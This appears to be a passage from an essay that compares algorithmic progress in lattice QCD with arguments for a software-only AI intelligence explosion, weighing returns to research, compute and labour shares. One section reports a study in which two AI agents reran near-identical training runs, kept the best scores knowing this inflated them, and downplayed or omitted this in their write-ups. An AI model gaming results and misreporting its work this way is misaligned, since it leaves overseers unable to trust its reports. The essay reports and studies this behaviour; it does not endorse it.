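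If computing stops growing and σ is 1, only labour still counts, with a third of the weight, and the returns fall to about 0.3. Estimates that use the number of published papers as the input start above 1, but the same correction brings them below 1 too. Ho and Whitfill consider all these data weak and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

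METR's assessment provides a rough check on the lowest ceilings. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, another Forethought study, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing. If so, software progress must be 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). That is above both ceilings for σ = 0.5. If METR is right, an elasticity that low is unlikely, but the result is little evidence for or against values between 0.8 and 1.

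### Algorithms in place of hardware

Lattice QCD provides another estimate of r. Algorithms have cut the work for a given result by a factor of 4,000 to 6,000 since 1987. Measured against labour alone, r could be below 1 only if research effort had grown by at least the same factor. Seven groups were already building computers for QCD by 1985, so a 4,000-fold increase would mean 28,000 groups today. By this measure, r was therefore well above 1.

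The answer changes if computing counts as an input. Computing power grew by a factor of between 10 million and 60 million in the same period. Suppose that labour grew tenfold, which is only a guess. Ho and Whitfill's method, applied in powers of ten with a weight of two thirds on computing, gives

r ≈ 3.7 ÷ (0.67 × 7.4 + 0.33 × 1) ≈ 0.7.

With fixed hardware and an elasticity of 1, this falls to about 0.2, and the loop would fizzle out.

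But the weight of two thirds comes from AI companies, and inventing lattice algorithms seems to have needed much less computing. Hasenbusch first tested his splitting of the determinant in a two-dimensional toy model, and Lüscher tested domain decomposition on eight nodes of a PC cluster. The same arithmetic gives returns above 1 with fixed hardware if computing's weight is below about a quarter. Lattice QCD therefore supports the software-only argument if researchers can find good algorithms with small experiments.

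A serious objection is that small experiments gave lattice physicists the wrong impression of a method's value, sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Hasenbusch's method showed a twofold gain in a toy model, and few could have guessed from that how much it would help with light quarks. Diffusion models worked well in two dimensions, but one needed far more computation than Hybrid Monte Carlo in a four-dimensional test at a realistic lattice spacing. Physicists needed the large experiments to find out which ideas mattered.

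Gains in AI also depend on the size of the computation. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed individual improvements from small models to see how much each contributed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computing needed by less than a factor of 10.

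They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. For the largest models of 2017, they extrapolated a factor of about 77. Similarly, the algorithms introduced in lattice QCD after 2001 helped most with the lightest quarks, which needed the most computing.

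Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. Replacing the LSTM contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributed 3.7. Together these make up 88 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The large factors are extrapolations, since the models in their tests had at most 29 million parameters. If they are roughly right, much of what looked like a steady series of discoveries came from using two of them on ever larger computers, and that source of growth would end if hardware stopped growing.

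Dependence on scale could also favour a software-only loop. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a larger fixed computing budget may then allow more improvement. A company that froze its hardware today would start with far more computing than the researchers of 2017 had.

Gains from separate improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues found that a set of improvements together gave a factor of 7.9, although their individual factors multiply to 21.7. The lattice total of 4,000 to 6,000 is also a product of factors from separate tests, so it may be too high.

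### Exponential costs

The returns parameter r describes research whose difficulty grows as a power of the software's efficiency. Lattice physicists repeatedly reduced power-law growth in the computing they needed, such as the steep rise as simulated quarks get lighter. They have not removed the exponential growth caused by the sign problem.

Nobody has shown that AI research contains a comparable barrier, but by one common measure, the computing needed to train better AI already grows exponentially with capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* merges many tests into one scale, on which a model's capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing used to train it. Each extra point therefore multiplies the computing required by the same factor.

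A loop can overcome this if each point also raises the productivity of AI research enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate, from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, but is rising.

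That calculation dates from September 2026, before METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues infer from the assessment that the benefit per point has recently grown. The sources also overlap, since Whitfill co-wrote both economic studies and the Epoch AI article, and he and Cunningham work at METR.

Even if some line of AI research does require exponentially growing computation, Forethought argues that one workable route to better AI would be enough. Companies could try better data, smaller experiments or new ways of combining models. Lattice physicists also tried many routes around the sign problem, but none let them simulate matter under the conditions inside a neutron star. They had to answer one particular question, though, while AI companies can pursue whichever improvements turn out to be feasible.

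### Catching errors without outside data

Automated researchers would have to notice their own mistakes. Lattice physicists sometimes did this without new measurements. For example, they ran rival methods on the same configurations to settle whether two nucleons bind. In other cases, such as the quenched spectrum and the nucleon's axial charge, they needed measured values to see that something was wrong with their calculations.

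Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents could make a discovery and report it honestly. They gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a way to improve an already trained language model. They compared the results with a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced this method.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 per cent after allowing for its slower training. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not improve performance.

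Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. The best of ten identical runs lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average by chance alone. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People had to check every result, which reduces the labour such agents save.

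Newer models, which had probably seen the paper during training, did better but still fell short of the original result, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article based on two case studies, reaches a similar conclusion. Many evaluations over the previous year had found that agents could make progress on AI research tasks where success is easy to verify, but the article points out that such tasks are narrow.

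Agents that failed these tests could still greatly accelerate research at Anthropic, because an agent can save researchers a lot of time on coding and routine experiments without being able to run a project alone. The forecasts for 2027 depend on agents also acquiring the judgement they lacked in these tests.

AI researchers can test a new model on fresh problems within hours, whereas lattice physicists may wait years for a measurement. A test on problems the agent had never seen would have exposed the inflated scores.

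But such tests reveal only what they measure. The quenched approximation looked sound when physicists compared it with the masses of light hadrons, but it failed for other quantities. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar risk for AI, that systems could get better at AI research tasks without improving at most other work. When Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models for METR, they found that measurement is also getting harder (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

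### Whether labour is the scarce input

Some delays in lattice QCD came from a shortage of ideas or people. More researchers, or faster ones, might have been quicker to combine the 1992 scheme for separate step sizes with a good way of splitting the quark force.

Faster coding does little to shorten a project with a long computer run, but physicists could respond by choosing projects with shorter runs. Forethought similarly argues that companies may reorganize their research to make good use of abundant labour. The elasticity for a whole field over several years could therefore be higher than for one project.

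Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour METR's result implies. Because capability depends on both software and training compute, software progress must be about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments have equal weights and σ is 1, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times after allowing for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

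Anthropic's staff report a labour gain of about 12 times, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. If computing has a weight of two thirds, the labour gain would have to be the cube of the gain in progress instead of the square, or 8 to 27 times before allowing for harder discoveries. Labour gains that large would show that thinking and coding had been a major constraint. They would also show how much a shortage of computing limits the benefit, since a tenfold increase in labour only doubles progress.

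Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic's computing was not held fixed, so this does not show what would happen if it were. Some models leave out computing limits. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates when AI labour can replace human labour, but does not consider whether a shortage of computing for experiments or training could stop the process.

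### Where the comparison breaks down

The central claim of the software-only argument is that better AI systems also become better at improving AI. Lattice QCD has no such feedback. A better algorithm reduces the computing needed for the next test, but people still have to think of the next idea, and the algorithm doesn't make them better at that. The field's history can therefore show how algorithms, machines and people limited progress, but not how strong the feedback would be in AI research.

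Lattice QCD's hardware also kept improving, and physicists often designed their algorithms for the latest machines. AI research done entirely in software would run on hardware that is fixed or grows slowly.

Lattice physicists also work with a fixed theory. The equations of QCD have not changed since the 1970s, and every valid formulation must give the same answer in the continuum limit. AI developers have no such limit to check against, and a technique that helps one generation of models may do little for the next. But an AI company can adopt a technique without knowing why it works or drawing up an error budget, so it may not need the years of cross-checking that the muon calculation required.

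Small experiments may be a better guide in AI than they were in lattice QCD. Language models improve along smooth curves as computing grows, so researchers can extend the curve from small runs to predict larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same slope for Transformers with and without the main design improvements since 2017, so small tests would have ranked the two versions correctly. But they also describe a widely used rule for balancing model size and training data that came from small models and proved wrong for large ones. Later researchers corrected it with a wider range of tests.

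Labour and computing also have different shares of spending in the two fields. The CP-PACS computer cost $22 million, or about $95,000 per person-year if all 33 members of the team had worked on the project full time from 1992 to 1999. That may not be far from the cost of employing them. Ho and Whitfill put computing's share at AI companies at 59 to 75 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour's share in research and development generally at about 70 per cent. If σ is 1, ten times as much labour makes progress 5 times as fast with a labour share of 70 per cent, 3.2 times as fast with a half, and 2.2 times as fast with a third.
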